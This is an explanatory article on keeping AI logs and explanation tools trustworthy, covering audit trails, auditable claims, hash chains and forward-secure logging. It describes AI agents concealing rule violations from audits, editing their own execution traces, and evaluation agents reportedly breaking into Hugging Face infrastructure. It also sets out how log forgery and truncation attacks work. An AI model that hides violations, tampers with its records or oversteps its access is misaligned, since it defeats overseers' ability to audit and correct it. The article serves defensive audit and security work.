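# The integrity of logs and explanation tools behind claims of AI transparency

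## How AI activity becomes a log or an explanation

A transparency claim is a statement about what an AI system did, or why, made to someone who did not see it happen. A bank makes one when it tells a rejected applicant that heavy debts led to the refusal, and a software company makes one when it assures a customer that a human approved every email its AI assistant sent. Because the listener cannot go back and observe the event, the claim is about as reliable as the records behind it.

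Most of those records are logs or reports from explanation tools. A log lists events in an AI system in time order, such as its inputs, its outputs, the tools it called and the approvals people gave. An explanation tool is software that reports why a model gave an output, for example by scoring how much each item of input data influenced it. Software produces both kinds of record, and several programs and usually several people handle them before an auditor reads them.

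### From the decision to the auditor's screen

Suppose a bank lets an AI agent handle applications for small loans. The agent consists of a language model and a harness, which is the code that runs the model, calls tools for it and usually writes its log. The agent reads an application, requests the applicant's file from a credit bureau, passes the figures to a separate scoring model that estimates the risk of default, and refuses the loan. Months later the applicant complains and an auditor opens the case. Everything the auditor sees has come through the logging pipeline, the software that captures events, then transports, stores and displays the records.

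At capture, the harness turns an event into a log entry, whose fields someone has chosen beforehand. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes common formats for such data. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* (a span is the record of one operation) provides fields for the agent's name and version, the conversation, the model requested and the model that answered. As of April 2026, its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* advised against recording instructions, inputs and outputs by default, because they are bulky and often sensitive, and left tool arguments and results optional. With those defaults, the bank's log would show that the agent called the credit bureau at 10:02, but would not include the query or the reply. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes the same gap for a database call and proposes separate measures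 of coverage, the share of relevant actions that appear in the log, and fidelity, the share of necessary fields recorded for each action. The bank's log would have high coverage but low fidelity.

Capture can also lose whole events by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming tasks, accepts one tool call per turn. If the model sends three in one reply, the harness rejects the reply, prompts the model for a single call, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found tool calls missing for this or a similar reason in 19 of 28 SWE-agent runs with one vendor's model, though each of those records looked complete and orderly. Audit entries for Microsoft's Copilot assistant could also lack the name of a file it had used, until Microsoft fixed the problem, according to Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025).

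Transport moves the entries off the machine where the agent runs. A forwarding program, which OpenTelemetry calls a collector, holds them in a queue and sends them to storage. OpenTelemetry's *Resiliency* guide describes how this can fail. If the destination stops responding, the collector retries for five minutes by default and then drops the oldest data. If the queue fills up first, it drops whatever arrives next. A crash erases any queue held only in memory. Operators can keep the queue on disk or send entries through a dedicated message system, but this gives them more infrastructure to run.

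Large providers can lose logs too. On 2 September 2024, some of Microsoft's monitoring programs began to malfunction while uploading log data. Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers' cloud security logs* traces the fault to a bug triggered by a fix for another logging bug. Cybersecurity Dive reported that customers lost some of their security logs from a period of more than two weeks. Microsoft said that no security breach was involved.

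Stored log entries can be lost when a disk fails, a migration goes wrong or the retention period ends before anyone complains. How easily someone can change them depends on the kind of store. Nian and colleagues rank stores on a four-level scale that starts with no protection and rises to append-only storage, then hash chains (logs in which each entry includes a fingerprint of the one before), then signed entries. Many business databases would be at the lowest level, where an administrator can edit a row without leaving a trace in it.

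The bank generates the explanation next, unless it did so at the moment of refusal and stored it with the log. Suppose the scoring model put the applicant's risk of default at 31%, and the bank refuses anyone above 25%. A simple explanation tool replaces the applicant's debts with those of an average applicant and runs the model again. The risk falls to 19%, so the tool attributes 12 percentage points to debt. It then restores the debts, replaces the applicant's short time in the current job with the average, and gets 28%, so it attributes 3 points to job history. The bank reports that debt was the main reason for the refusal.

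This calculation needs the exact input and the exact version of the model. If the credit file was not captured, the tool has to use the file as it stands months later. If the bank has since retrained the scoring model, the tool may describe a model that was not used to score the application. The result also depends on which applicants are included in the average. With the same model and application, a comparison with the average refused applicant, who also carries heavy debts, might attribute only 2 points to debt and rank it below job history.

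At the display stage, a dashboard queries the database, filters the entries and shows the results. A wrong time zone or a limit on the number of rows can hide the credit bureau call from the auditor even though the entry is still in the database.

### Who could alter the record

Apart from accidents, three parties could change the record: an outsider who breaks in, the operator (here the bank and its staff) and the AI agent. Their opportunities differ from stage to stage.

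| Stage | Outsider | Operator | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | Changes the harness so that it skips events | Configures the harness to leave out certain events | Gives a false account of its own steps, which the harness files |
| Transport | Intercepts entries on the network | Adds a filter that drops or rewrites entries | Changes the forwarding settings, if it has rights on that machine |
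| Storage | Deletes the traces of a break-in | Edits or deletes entries after a complaint | Edits log files that its tools can reach |
| Explanation | Swaps the model or data that the tool reads | Picks the comparison or model version that gives the most presentable reason | Offers a reason unrelated to the calculation |
| Display | Alters the page the auditor sees | Shows a selection of entries | Omits events from a summary it writes for the auditor |

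*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that an attacker who takes over an agent could erase the evidence of the takeover unless the log resists tampering. The survey also notes that the cybersecurity centre of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology wants logs that resist tampering by the agent systems themselves. How far an agent could tamper with a log depends on its permissions. A bank that gives an agent broad access to the bank's servers, for example, may also have given it access to the log.

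The operator can alter or delete log entries without breaking in, since its staff administer every program in the pipeline. *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, a Washington Post report by Thadani and Siddiqui, describes a 2019 crash in Florida involving a Tesla running the Autopilot driver-assistance software. The car sent Tesla's servers a snapshot of what its cameras had detected, then marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas normally do. Testimony from Tesla's Autopilot team indicated that someone at the company had probably deleted the server copy. Tesla told the victims' lawyers that it did not have the data. In 2024 a hacker working for the plaintiffs recovered it from the car's computer, along with confirmation that Tesla had received it within moments of the crash. Tesla denied hiding anything. The judge did not find sufficient evidence that the failure to produce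 the data was intentional, but she ordered Tesla to pay the plaintiffs' costs of retrieving it. Without the car's copy, there would have been little evidence to argue over, because a missing entry looks the same whether a bug, a careless employee or a dishonest one removed it.

### What an AI audit trail records

An auditor examining a loan refusal needs a record of the events that led to it, including which model was running, what data had shaped it and who had allowed it to decide on loans. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) sets out what that record should contain. The paper starts from the premise that banks and hospitals already hold much of this information but scatter it across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads.

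Their trail begins with pretraining, the first and largest round of a model's training. It records the sources and licences of the text, the filtering steps and the dataset versions. A company that buys a model instead of training one starts by recording which version it chose, under what restrictions, and who is responsible for it. The next entries link any further training to a specific dataset, and the test results to the decision to release the model. At deployment, the trail records the prompts, the text-generation settings, the tools the model may use, the safety filters, and who may change or withdraw the system. Once the system is in use, the trail records usage, changes in performance, incidents and repairs.

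Human decisions go into the same log as technical events. Ojewale and colleagues define three types: an approval, a waiver that allows an exception to the normal controls, and an attestation, which is a formal statement such as "we hold a licence for these data". Each entry includes the decision-maker's name, the reason and the scope.

The architecture has three layers. In the Capture layer, small pieces of code called emitters produce events from training software, deployment tools and live services, while a command-line program collects the human decisions. The Store layer keeps the events in an append-only log. The Use layer lets an auditor verify the log, filter it and export part of it, and can also log each export. Every event has the same core fields, including a time, an actor, an event type, and identifiers for the model, the dataset and the deployment. The auditor might search for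 the loan agent's deployment identifier and find that the bank had approved the agent for loans up to a certain sum, and that someone had changed its prompt on the Friday before the refusal.

The evidence for the design is a working prototype, a small open-source library that plugs into common training and web software. Ojewale and colleagues illustrate it with two invented cases, a mortgage assistant and a tool that drafts clinical notes, and leave trials with real auditors to future work. They also acknowledge that a trail shows the order of events and who authorised them, but not whether one event caused another, and that more logging would not change this. For example, a trail could record a prompt change on Friday and a refusal on Tuesday, but the two may be unrelated.

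### Four properties of a trustworthy record

People often call a record reliable without saying in what respect. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) notes that an international standard for financial auditing distinguishes whether the recorded events happened from whether every event was recorded. For AI records, it helps to distinguish four properties.

Integrity means that a record has not changed since the harness wrote it. The loan file has integrity if the income figure the auditor reads in June is the one the harness stored in March.

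Completeness means that the log contains every event of the relevant kind. If the agent requested two credit files and the log shows only one, the log is incomplete, even if nobody has altered it. Ojewale and colleagues write that verifying a trail shows it to be "complete relative to the stored log". This is a weaker guarantee, because verification cannot detect an event that was never stored.

The source of a record is authentic if the record comes from the software and model it names. If the log names one version of the scoring model but another produced the 31%, the entry has the wrong source. This can happen without bad faith. OpenTelemetry warns that the provider name in a log may differ from the actual provider, because many companies offer their models through the same type of interface. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) notes that a model card, the standard published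 description of a model, carries no cryptographic guarantee that the deployed model is the one it describes. According to a figure cited in the same paper, 45.6% of organisations run their agents on shared access keys, and an entry under a shared key does not identify which agent acted.

An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually drove the model's output. The bank's tool would give an unfaithful explanation if it listed debt as the reason when the scoring model had relied on the applicant's postcode. The agent's own explanations may be unfaithful too. If the log contains the sentence "I refused because income was too low", even a perfect log proves only that the model produced that sentence, not that income influenced the refusal.

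A log and its explanation can have any one of these four properties without the other three. If the harness skips the second credit request, records the wrong model version and attaches an explanation from a faulty tool, but nobody edits the file afterwards, the file has only integrity. If the harness records every event, but with the wrong version and a faulty explanation, and a clerk later changes the income figure, the log has only completeness. A log that comes from exactly the software and model it names can still have a gap, an edited figure and a misleading explanation. An explanation tool that runs on the right model and input can identify the true reason for the refusal even if the log is edited, incomplete and wrong about the version.

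### Hashes, signatures, commitments and proofs

Most technical methods for protecting these properties use a few cryptographic tools. The simplest is the hash, a short fingerprint of data. SHA-256, the hash function in Ojewale and colleagues' library, turns a file of any length into 256 bits. Changing one digit of the applicant's income produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same fingerprint. An auditor who noted the fingerprint in March can tell in June whether the file has changed. If the only copy of the fingerprint is stored with the file, the check offers little protection, because whoever edits the file can compute a new fingerprint.

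A digital signature adds a secret, the signer's private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly these data. A valid signature on the refusal links it to a key, but the entry may still be false, and a thief who copies the key can produce equally valid signatures.

A commitment is a published value that fixes the bank's scoring model without revealing it, so the bank cannot later pass off a different model as the original. A common way to make one is to hash the data together with a long random number. The random number prevents guessing when the data has few possible values. If the bank hashed only the word "approve" or "refuse", anyone could hash both words and see which one matched.

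A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone carried out a computation correctly, without revealing anything else about its secret inputs. The bank could prove that the model in the envelope gives this application a risk of 31% while keeping the model confidential. The proof would cover only the arithmetic, so it would still check out if the credit bureau had sent the wrong person's file.

These tools make records tamper-evident, which people often confuse with tamper-proof. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) gives the usual definition of a tamper-evident trail, one in which later changes, deletions or gaps are detectable. A tamper-proof log would make such changes impossible, and Zhao says an audit cannot establish that. Detection depends on someone checking the log with a fingerprint or key that the tamperer could not replace. Even then, the auditor learns only that an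 entry has changed or gone missing, and has to look elsewhere for its original contents.

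## Why a transparency claim depends on who could change the record

A record supports a claim only if it would probably have looked different had the claim been false. Suppose the bank assures a regulator that a loan officer reviewed every refusal its agent made in June, and the log shows an officer's name beside each refusal. If the log accepts a name only at the moment of review and nobody at the bank can edit it later, the names are good evidence. If a clerk could have added the names the night before the audit, the log could look the same whether or not an officer had reviewed the refusals.

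How much a full list of names should reassure the auditor depends on whether anyone could have filled in missing names, as some invented numbers show. Before opening the log, the auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that the bank skipped some reviews. A bank that did every review always has a full list. If a bank that skipped some could fill in the gaps, and would do so 90% of the time, a full list lowers the auditor's estimate only to about 9%. If nobody could fill in the gaps, and skipped reviews would leave a visible gap 95% of the time, the same list lowers the estimate to about 0.6%.

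*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to agents that handle supplier invoices. One fault it considers is an operator altering the log of exceptions after the fact. The change goes undetected in an ordinary log but breaks a cryptographic proof in a tamper-evident one. The comparison is an analysis of what each arrangement makes possible, not an experiment.

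### What makes a claim auditable

"A person approves every external email" sounds like something an auditor could check. Zhao uses it to show how much such a sentence leaves open, including what counts as approval, which months it covers and where the approvals are on record. On Zhao's definition, a claim is auditable when it specifies four things:

- the policy, with its version;
- the actions and the period covered;
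- the records needed, which the auditor must be able to obtain from named writers;
- the decision rule, which fixes what evidence leads to what verdict.

The operator and the auditor agree on all four before anyone reaches a verdict. Otherwise an operator who found an awkward email in the log could decide afterwards that its recipient didn't count as external. The auditor can tell that the claim "our agent is safe" fails the definition without opening any files.

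Zhao adapts the definition from professional auditing, where an accountant must ask whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence obtainable before accepting certain kinds of work. The requirement to name writers matters most for AI agents. A record's writer may be the agent itself, a server that issues permissions, or a gateway that relays the agent's outgoing messages. An auditor who does not know which of them wrote a record cannot judge who could have changed it. Legal duties to keep logs do not fill this gap, since the EU's AI Act requires logging for high-risk systems without specifying which records would settle a particular claim.

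In Zhao's example, a firm has an agent that summarises the documents in a case folder and emails them. Version 3 of the firm's policy P-7 requires every email with an attachment to an outside address to fall within a grant, a permission issued by the firm's authorization server that names the recipient and the hash of the attachment. One grant may cover several documents for the same recipient, and a signed-in person must approve it before the agent sends the email. The auditable version of the claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an external address between 1 and 31 March 2026 complied with this policy. This is narrower than the original sentence, which also covered emails without attachments and had no end date.

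Three records are relevant to the claim, and a different system writes each one. The agent writes its own log, which the operator supplies. The authorization server writes the log of grants, which the firm's identity team exports. Every external email must pass through the mail gateway, which writes the delivery log, and the IT department exports that log.

The decision rule allows three verdicts. The claim is *contradicted* if the records establish that an authentic action within its scope violated the policy. If the violation is that something is missing, such as a grant, the log that should contain it has to be complete for the relevant period. The claim is *supported* if there is evidence that the records captured every action in scope, and each action complied. Otherwise it is *undecidable*, and the auditor names the missing record.

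### One claim in five states of evidence

Zhao invented the records in this case for teaching and did not run an agent. The case follows the March claim through five states of evidence, labelled A to E.

In State A the auditor has only the agent's configuration, which allows the agent to send email to any domain and includes an approval step. The configuration shows what the agent could do but does not record what it sent, so the auditor cannot tell whether the claim about March is true without records of the emails sent.

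State B concerns one email, tx-19. The agent's log names a grant. The authorization server's log shows that a user called Alvarez approved that grant at 10:02:11 for the same recipient and attachment, and the gateway's log shows the delivery at 10:02:15. The gateway computed the attachment's hash itself, and it matches. The server's log establishes the approval, and the gateway's log confirms that the agent sent what Alvarez had approved, so this email complied with the policy. The claim as a whole still needs the same match for every other delivery in March.

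Email tx-23, in State C, went to a press address on 6 March. The agent's log contains a confirmation under Alvarez's account, made in the agent's own chat interface, but no reference to a grant. The gateway's log shows that the email left the firm. The server's log is complete for the period in which a grant could have been issued, and it contains none for this email, which contradicts the March claim. The confirmation does not change this result, because the policy requires a grant from the server and the only source for the confirmation is the agent's interface. Alvarez may well have wanted the email to go out, but the verdict does not cover that or who is legally responsible.

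In State D, the agent's entry for email tx-31 lists no grant and lacks the identifier that would link it to other logs. The server's log for that hour would have settled whether a grant existed, but the firm lost it while moving to new storage. No surviving record contains a grant, but one may have existed, so the verdict for this email is undecidable.

State E is the one most likely to mislead a hurried auditor. The agent's log is signed and hash-chained, and it passes every check. It lists three external emails with attachments, but the gateway's log shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the same account. The gateway's log cannot settle which of these happened, because it identifies only the account. The verdict for the fourth email is undecidable until the auditor has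 a further record that shows who sent it, such as the gateway's identifier for the program that connected to it.

### The same-records lemma

In States A, D and E, the auditor's records are consistent both with a history in which the agent followed the policy and with one in which it did not. Zhao states this as a lemma.

A history here means everything that happened in the period, including the records it left. A decision rule is sound if it uses only the records, returns "supported" only when the claim is true, and returns "contradicted" only when the claim is false. The lemma is that if two histories leave identical records, but the claim is true in one and false in the other, a sound rule must return "undecidable" for both.

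The records are the same in both histories, so the rule returns the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong in the history where the claim is false, and "contradicted" would be wrong in the history where it is true, so the verdict must be "undecidable".

For example, an agent sends emails *a* and *b* with valid grants and email *c* without one, and leaves *c* out of its log. The log then lists only *a* and *b*, just as it would if the agent had never sent *c*, so reading it can't distinguish the two cases. A gateway outside the agent's control can show the difference, because it records *c* only if the agent sent it. If the server's complete log contains no grant for *c*, the gateway's record contradicts the claim.

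Zhao assumes that the audited party may leave out actions but never invents them, and that independent writers are accurate and beyond its control. The paper uses these assumptions to derive further results about events missing from intact logs, but the proof of the lemma does not use them, so the lemma applies equally to edited records. If the clerk can add officers' names after the fact, the same list could result whether the officers did the reviews or the clerk made them up. A sound rule that uses only this list can therefore never confirm the bank's claim, even if the claim is true. In this sense, integrity is a precondition for a transparency claim, because a record that an interested party could have changed without trace cannot prove that party right.

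The lemma sets a strict standard, since a sound rule is never wrong, and an auditor might object that real audits do not aim at certainty. An auditor who accepts some risk of error can still learn something from an editable log, particularly if few people had access or the edits would have taken a lot of work. But the auditor has to estimate how likely tampering was, and the log itself does not help with that. In the invented example above, that estimate made the difference between 9% and 0.6%.

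### Why one exception is enough to refute a claim

In State C, a single email disproved a claim about a whole month. Zhao proves that this reasoning holds generally for policies like P-7. If the records show an action within the claim's scope, and a complete log of grants has none that covers it, the claim is false in every history that fits those records. The auditor can therefore reject the claim without knowing about the other emails. Even if the agent sent 500 emails in March and the records of 400 have disappeared, tx-23 still contradicts the claim.

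Supporting the claim takes much more evidence. The auditor would need reason to believe that the gateway's log contains every delivery in March, and would then have to match each of the 500 deliveries to a grant. After 499 matches the claim would still lack support, because the last email could be the exception. The evidence supports the claim only if it would have shown any exception that existed. The agent's own log does not meet that standard, because an agent that broke the policy could also have left out the entry.

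A refutation also depends on who could change the record, but the possible suspects are different. An administrator who could delete grants from the server's log might have deleted the one for tx-23. An intruder who could write to both the agent's log and the gateway's log might have invented the email. Zhao's model rules out both possibilities by assumption, but an auditor would have to rule them out by checking who had access. An operator has little reason to forge evidence against itself, so an entry in its own log that shows an unapproved email is more credible than one that shows an approval. The entry showing the unapproved email is less credible if a competitor or a disgruntled employee could have planted it.

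The method is still untested. Zhao describes a test that would involve planting known violations among complete records, deleting some of the records, signing the shortened log again, and counting how often auditors reach the wrong verdict.

### How the prospect of an audit changes the record

The lemma assumes the records are fixed by the time the auditor arrives. But people and AI systems that expect an audit can prepare for it, and more auditing may lead to more preparation. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) analyses this with an economic model.

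In the model, an AI agent chooses between an authorised action and an unauthorised one. If it chooses the unauthorised action, it also chooses how much to conceal. Concealment lowers the agent's payoff but makes an audit less likely to find the violation. Some types of agent gain more than others from breaking the rules. The provider, the company that trains the agent, commits in advance to a lottery over how it will evaluate the agent's work, and the agent knows the odds. The provider also writes the agent's training objective, including the size of the penalty.

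In the standard economic theory of enforcement, which goes back to Gary Becker, an offender stops when the expected penalty exceeds the gain, so audits can be rare if the penalty is large enough. Concealment complicates this. In a simplified example with invented numbers, the penalty for a detected violation is 40 points, and an agent can give up 3 points to hide a violation so that three out of four audits miss it. One agent would gain 4 points from the violation and another would gain 10.

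| | Audits of 5% of tasks | Audits of 15% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of an open violation | 2 points | 6 points |
| Expected cost of a concealed violation | 3.5 points | 4.5 points |
| Agent that gains 4 points | Violates openly | Follows the rules |
| Agent that gains 10 points | Violates openly | Violates and conceals |
| Chance of catching a given violation | 5% | 3.75% |

Tripling the audits stops the first agent, because it would now lose more than it gained from a violation, even a concealed one. The second agent still gains from the violation but now does better by concealing it, so the provider is less likely to catch this agent than before the audits tripled.

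Gans and Holden prove the general version. Stronger auditing deters some agents and raises concealment among those that continue, so the chance of catching a remaining violator can fall, and the harm it does to third parties can rise. The chance of catching a violator does not always fall. In the example, audits of 30% of tasks would catch the second agent 7.5% of the time. Still, a drop in detected violations after an increase in auditing is hard to interpret, because agents may be behaving better or hiding their violations better.

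How much a provider can do about this depends on whether the evidence survives. In the example, the provider could deter the second agent by auditing more than 70% of tasks, or by leaving audits at 15% and raising the penalty above about 187 points. Penalties for human offenders are limited by factors such as wealth, but a provider that writes the agent's objective can set them as high as it likes. Neither measure would work, however, if the agent could erase all the evidence by giving up 3 points, because it would still gain 10 from the violation and never face the penalty. Gans and Holden show that whenever agents lose less by erasing the evidence than they gain from the violation, no penalty or frequency of audits will deter every type of agent. The provider then has to secure better evidence, make concealment harder or increase what the agent loses by it, or reduce what the agent gains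 by breaking the rules, for instance by giving credit to an agent that stops when it cannot finish a task properly.

Even when the evidence survives, rare audits deter every type of agent only if the penalty can exceed the reward for the task and the agent cannot learn in advance which tasks the provider will audit. Rare audits with severe penalties are the most vulnerable to an agent that tries to learn this.

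These results are theoretical, and Gans and Holden note that real AI agents may differ in two ways. A penalty written into the objective may not change how the trained agent ranks its options, and an agent may give up nothing when it uses the provider's own computers to conceal its actions. They add that the mechanisms also apply to people. If the bank's staff can edit the log, they could respond to a stricter audit schedule by tidying the log while skipping just as many reviews.

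### AI agents and the systems that record them

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, treats the agent as one of the parties that might tamper with the record. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, published on METR's website, Rein (2026) argues that developers who want to guard against an adversarial agent should treat its transcripts, reasoning and other outputs as untrusted input. Security engineers use this term for data that an attacker may have shaped, such as text a stranger types into a web form. Rein concludes that the systems that record and display an agent's activity are security-critical infrastructure. On this view, the bank should protect its logging software and audit dashboard as carefully as its payment system.

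Rein also observes that current AI systems still seem fairly bad at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers, and that recent incidents left a great deal of evidence. In the best-known case, in July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that the agents left about 1,300 transcripts, which included their raw reasoning, and a message board with about 1.2 million file fragments. Gans and Holden apply their model to the incident and also find that the evidence of the main violation survived. In their account, the problem was the agents' incentives. The agents expected to lose at most the credit for a task, and most of the tasks they discussed had never been solved by any OpenAI model, so they had nothing to lose by an unauthorised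 attempt.

METR's investigators had more evidence than they could read, so they used AI systems to help, at a cost of roughly $400,000. Hall and Thompson describe the resulting doubt about whether these systems had accurately reported what the other agents did. Even when the transcripts are intact, an investigation can therefore rely on a summary that nobody has fully checked.

The plentiful evidence from known incidents is only partly reassuring, because investigators mostly learn of incidents that leave traces and cannot tell from these how many others left none. In *LLM Agents Can Easily Tamper With Their Own Traces*, Qin, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) found that nine of the ten agent set-ups they tested could alter their own execution records when given full access to the machine. The UK's AI Security Institute has since given a less favourable picture than Rein's. Its *How AI systems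 are becoming harder to monitor*, published on 2 December 2026, reports that several of the properties that allow monitors to catch a misbehaving system are weakening, according to its pre-release tests of models. METR lists two exercises in 2026, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, in which testers spent three weeks attacking a company's internal monitoring and found new vulnerabilities.

### Does an honest operator need any of this?

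Even an honest operator that never edits its logs can lose records, as Microsoft's customers did when a bug interrupted the collection of their security logs. Such an operator may still feel that safeguards for logs are meant for others, and it may resent paying to prove that it hasn't changed anything.

In State D, Alvarez approved email tx-31, but the storage migration erased the approval, so the firm complied with its policy and can no longer show it. Zhao argues that reporting a violation here would be an error, and that the auditor should report the lost log as a separate failure of record-keeping. That is fair to the firm, but the recipient's lawyers may disagree, because the gap falls in exactly the hour in dispute. If the firm had given an outsider a fingerprint of the log just after the migration, it could show that the log has not changed since, and so that nobody removed the approval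 after the dispute began. It would still need a second copy of the log to recover the approval.

Disputes also arise between parties who are both honest. Suppose the bank's log shows that the credit bureau reported debts of $40,000 for the applicant, and the bureau's log shows $14,000. A bug in either company's software could have produced the difference. Each company trusts its own log but could have edited it, so neither the other company nor the applicant has reason to trust it. If the bureau had signed its reply and the bank had kept the signed copy, anyone with the bureau's public key could check which figure the bureau sent.

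An operator is also more than one person, and the directors who vouch for the log may be honest and still not know what an administrator, a contractor or an intruder did to it. When they tell a regulator that nobody changed the record, they are making a transparency claim, and they need evidence for it too.

The objection is sound when no outsider has to rely on the record. A developer who reads an agent's log only to find bugs can use an ordinary text file. The text file is no longer enough once the developer sells the agent to the bank and promises that a person approves every refusal.

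## How hash chains and changing keys expose later edits

The simplest improvement on an ordinary text file is a hash chain. Each time the bank's harness writes an entry, it also stores a hash computed from the entry, its number and the hash of the entry before:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, i, eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the text of entry i, H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and h₀ is an agreed starting value, often all zeros. Each hash depends on the one before it, so the last hash depends on every entry in the log.

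### Editing one entry out of five

Suppose the scoring model put an applicant's risk of default at 21%, below the bank's limit of 25%, but the agent refused the loan anyway. After the applicant complains, a clerk changes the 21% in the log to 31%. The table uses invented four-character hashes, whereas SHA-256 hashes have 64 characters.

| Entry | Text | Stored hash | Hash recomputed after the edit |
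|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Application opened | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | Credit file received | a940 | a940 |
| 3 | Risk of default 21%, edited to 31% | 52bd | e80f |
| 4 | Loan refused | 0f66 | b213 |
| 5 | Letter sent | c3a7 | 49d8 |

A verifier recomputes the hashes in order from the starting value. The first two match the stored ones and the third does not, so the verifier reports a break at entry 3. Hashes 4 and 5 also differ, although nobody touched those entries, because each hash depends on the one before it. To check for other edits, the verifier can restart from the stored hash of entry 3, which is 52bd. Hashing 52bd with the text of entry 4 gives 0f66, which matches the stored hash, so entry 4 is as the harness wrote it. If the clerk had deleted entry 3 instead, the numbering would jump from 2 to 4, and the stored hash of entry 4 would not match one computed from the hash of entry 2.

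A more careful clerk also replaces the stored hash of entry 3 with e80f. Entry 3 now passes, and the break moves to entry 4. The clerk replaces entry 4's hash with b213, which moves the break to entry 5, and then replaces entry 5's hash, c3a7, with 49d8, which leaves no break. Anyone who can write to the whole log can do this, because the calculation involves no secret. A short script could redo a million entries in seconds.

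The forgery fails only if someone has kept one of the original hashes where the clerk can't alter it. An auditor who noted c3a7 in March would see that the log now ends in 49d8. She would know that at least one of the five entries had changed but not which, since the forged chain is consistent throughout. If she had also noted a940, she could rule out the first two entries.

### Keys that change after every entry

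A message authentication code, or MAC, is a short tag computed from some data and a secret key, and nobody can produce the right tag without the key. If the harness tags every hash in the chain, the clerk can still compute the new hash of entry 3, e80f, but cannot make a valid tag for it. A digital signature would serve the same purpose.

However, the harness needs its key to write each new entry, so the key has to be on the machine that keeps the log. An intruder who takes over that machine can rewrite the log and use the key to tag every entry.

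In the late 1990s, cryptographers devised logs that change the key after every entry, so that someone who breaks in at time t cannot forge entries from before t. This property is called forward integrity. In *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, Ma and Tsudik credit Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee with first defining it for logs. Bellare and Yee (2001) gave constructions with security proofs in *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography* and applied them to access logs on machines that intruders might break into.

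The best-known design comes from Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey, who set it out in a conference paper, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, and then in a journal article, *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999). One machine writes the log and might fall to an attacker. A second, trusted machine holds a copy of the first key, A₁. Leaving out some details, the logging machine does three things for each entry:

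1. It computes the tag Zᵢ = MAC(Aᵢ, hᵢ) and stores it with the entry.
2. It derives the next key, Aᵢ₊₁ = H(Aᵢ).
3. It erases Aᵢ.

Suppose an intruder takes over just after entry 4, when the only key on the machine is A₅. To change the risk figure in entry 3 undetected, the intruder would need A₃, but nobody can feasibly run the hash function backwards twice to get it from A₅. The trusted machine can compute A₃ because it starts from A₁ and runs the function forwards. In the full design, the logging machine also encrypts each entry under a key derived from Aᵢ, so the intruder cannot read the old entries either.

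Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that an intruder controls what the log records from the moment of the break-in. They also note that no cryptography can stop the intruder from deleting old entries, and that the deletion goes undetected until the logging machine next communicates with the trusted one. An intruder who breaks in before the machine has replaced the current key can also forge the latest entry.

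They incorrectly write that a correct tag on any hash in the chain is in effect a tag on all the entries before it, and their procedure for reading a log that is still on the machine checks only the last tag. Ma and Tsudik show how an intruder can exploit this. The intruder who holds A₅ edits entry 3, recomputes the hashes of entries 3 and 4, and writes a new entry 5 with a valid tag. The tags on entries 3 and 4 are now wrong, but a verifier who checks only the last one will accept the log. The trusted machine will detect the forgery later if it receives the log and checks every tag. A verifier should therefore check them all from the start.

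Another weakness is that the protection depends on the machine erasing its old keys, which an outsider cannot observe. If the bank's administrators copied A₁ on the first day, they can derive every later key and rewrite the log whenever they like. Forward integrity protects the bank from intruders, and from an agent that gains access to the log halfway through a task, but it does much less for an applicant who distrusts the bank.

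MACs also have a drawback in disputes, because anyone who can check a tag can make one. If the bank and its regulator both hold A₁, each could accuse the other of forging an entry. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) uses public-key cryptography to separate writing a log from verifying it. A regulator could then check the bank's log without being able to forge it, though the bank could still forge entries if it had kept an early private key.

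### Cutting off the end of the log

An intruder often gains most by removing the last few entries, because they record the break-in. If the intruder deletes entries 4 and 5, entries 1 to 3 still form a correct chain with genuine tags. Ma and Tsudik call this a truncation attack and point out that neither Bellare and Yee's scheme nor Schneier and Kelsey's detects it unless the trusted machine knows how many entries there should be.

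Numbering the entries reveals deletions from the middle of a log, but deletions from the end can go unnoticed unless someone keeps the latest number elsewhere. In Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, the machine ends a finished log by writing a closing entry and erasing the last key, so nobody can later shorten the log and close it again at an earlier point. The bank's agent works every day, so its log has no natural end, but the harness could close one file each night and open another. An undetected cut could then remove only that day's entries.

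Regular heartbeat entries narrow this further. The harness writes an entry every minute, even when nothing has happened. If the auditor collects the log at 11:00 and it stops at 10:04, more than 50 heartbeats are missing. The intruder cannot supply them, because the first entry after the cut would need a key that the machine has already erased. A power failure at 10:04 would leave the same log, so the auditor also needs some evidence that the machine was running. Ma and Tsudik object that writing entries at a fixed rate is a poor use of a machine whose events come at uneven intervals. For the bank, one heartbeat a minute would add only 1,440 short entries a day.

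Ma and Tsudik prefer to combine all the tags into one. In the version that later systems use, the machine keeps a running tag:

Tᵢ = Tᵢ₋₁ ⊕ MAC(Kᵢ, eᵢ)

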